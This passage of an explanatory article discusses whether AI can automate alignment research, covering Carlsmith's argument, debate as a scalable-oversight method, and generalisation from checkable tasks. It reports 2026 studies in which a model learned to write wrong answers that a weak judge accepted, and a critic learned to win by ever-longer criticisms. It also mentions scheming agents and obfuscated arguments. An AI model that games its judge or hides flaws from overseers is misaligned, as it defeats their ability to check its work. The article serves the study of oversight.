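Whether an idea counts as normal science depends on how people can test it, not on how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because astronomers could check its predictions.

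Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also want AI to do biology and physics, so they will spend heavily on ways to check that kind of work. Agents that are good at experiments could run many on how to supervise AI systems, which would help people automate the conceptual part of the research later. He concludes that "we have a real shot", but thinks the effort could easily fail because time ran out or the agents were scheming.

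Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which work is hardest to evaluate. They differ mainly in how much help the easier work will provide. One difficulty for Carlsmith's view is that ordinary experiments also need conceptual judgement, because someone has to notice when an experiment does not measure what the researchers think it does. A person can usually confirm such a mistake once an AI reviewer points it out, but has nothing to confirm if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. AI audits of Lean statements had the same problem.

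An overall safety assessment has to draw conclusions that go beyond the experimental results it combines. Engineers do this when they assess a new rocket or nuclear plant, so it may also be possible for AI. But engineers can learn from decades of accidents and rely on a well-tested understanding of the physics, and nobody has anything comparable for AI systems more capable than people.

### Debate

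If people cannot judge a piece of research alone, AI systems might help them. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker AI decides who is right. If one debater claims that a model is safe, the other can attack the weakest step, and the judge only has to rule on that step instead of checking everything. Irving and three other researchers wrote the AISI paper, which expresses doubts about debate. According to 80,000 Hours, he has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI.

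Results from 2026 are encouraging where a program can check the answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

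The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words, although some real flaws take longer to explain. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players.

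A critic also has to know more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it, and debate made no difference. Further rounds after the first criticism added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks that a program cannot mark.

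In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but with 507 people spread over five experiments, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% that guessing would give. The starting point was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others.

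AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a problem for companies that also want to automate the judging, because they would have to find out which judges benefit from debate on questions where they don't know the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections that better judges would not fully answer. First, breaking a hard question into smaller ones may leave some that still require judgement. A debate about a safety assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the new model, a question on which experts could disagree. The debate would still be useful if this question were easier than the original, but nobody knows how often it would be.

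Their other objection is that correct individual answers may not combine into a correct overall assessment. Debate works most naturally for a chain of deductions, where the conclusion must be true if every step is, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the illustration with ten studies, a judge could correctly approve every study and still arrive at odds of 1,024 to 1. A critic could win by pointing out that the studies might share a flaw, but only if it had thought of that possibility.

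Debaters may also produce arguments so complicated that neither side can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to prevent this. The proposal is theoretical and does not remove the need to combine correlated evidence.

### Generalisation from checkable tasks

The other proposed remedy is to train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Some transfer does happen. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a program marking the answers, and its score on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. But the same model reached 61.2% when it was trained instead on ordinary chat requests, with replies scored by a second model trained on human preferences. Both versions were about equally good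 at maths.

The second method relies on people's ability to recognise a good reply. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that write well. Good writing is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise, so developers can train for it directly. Success at this is little evidence that the same training would work on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

They suggest training on a closely related task instead. For example, to teach an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A program can score those predictions, and a system that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models lie. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the system will have learned to predict the results of flawed tests. People would have to judge its new experiments to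 find out whether it had learned the intended skill, which they cannot do reliably.

A good theory of how AI systems generalise would avoid that circle, but researchers do not have one yet. In the meantime, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can also mark. Researchers could give an AI system the notes from a project that finished after its training cutoff, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that held up. Another team could hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find.
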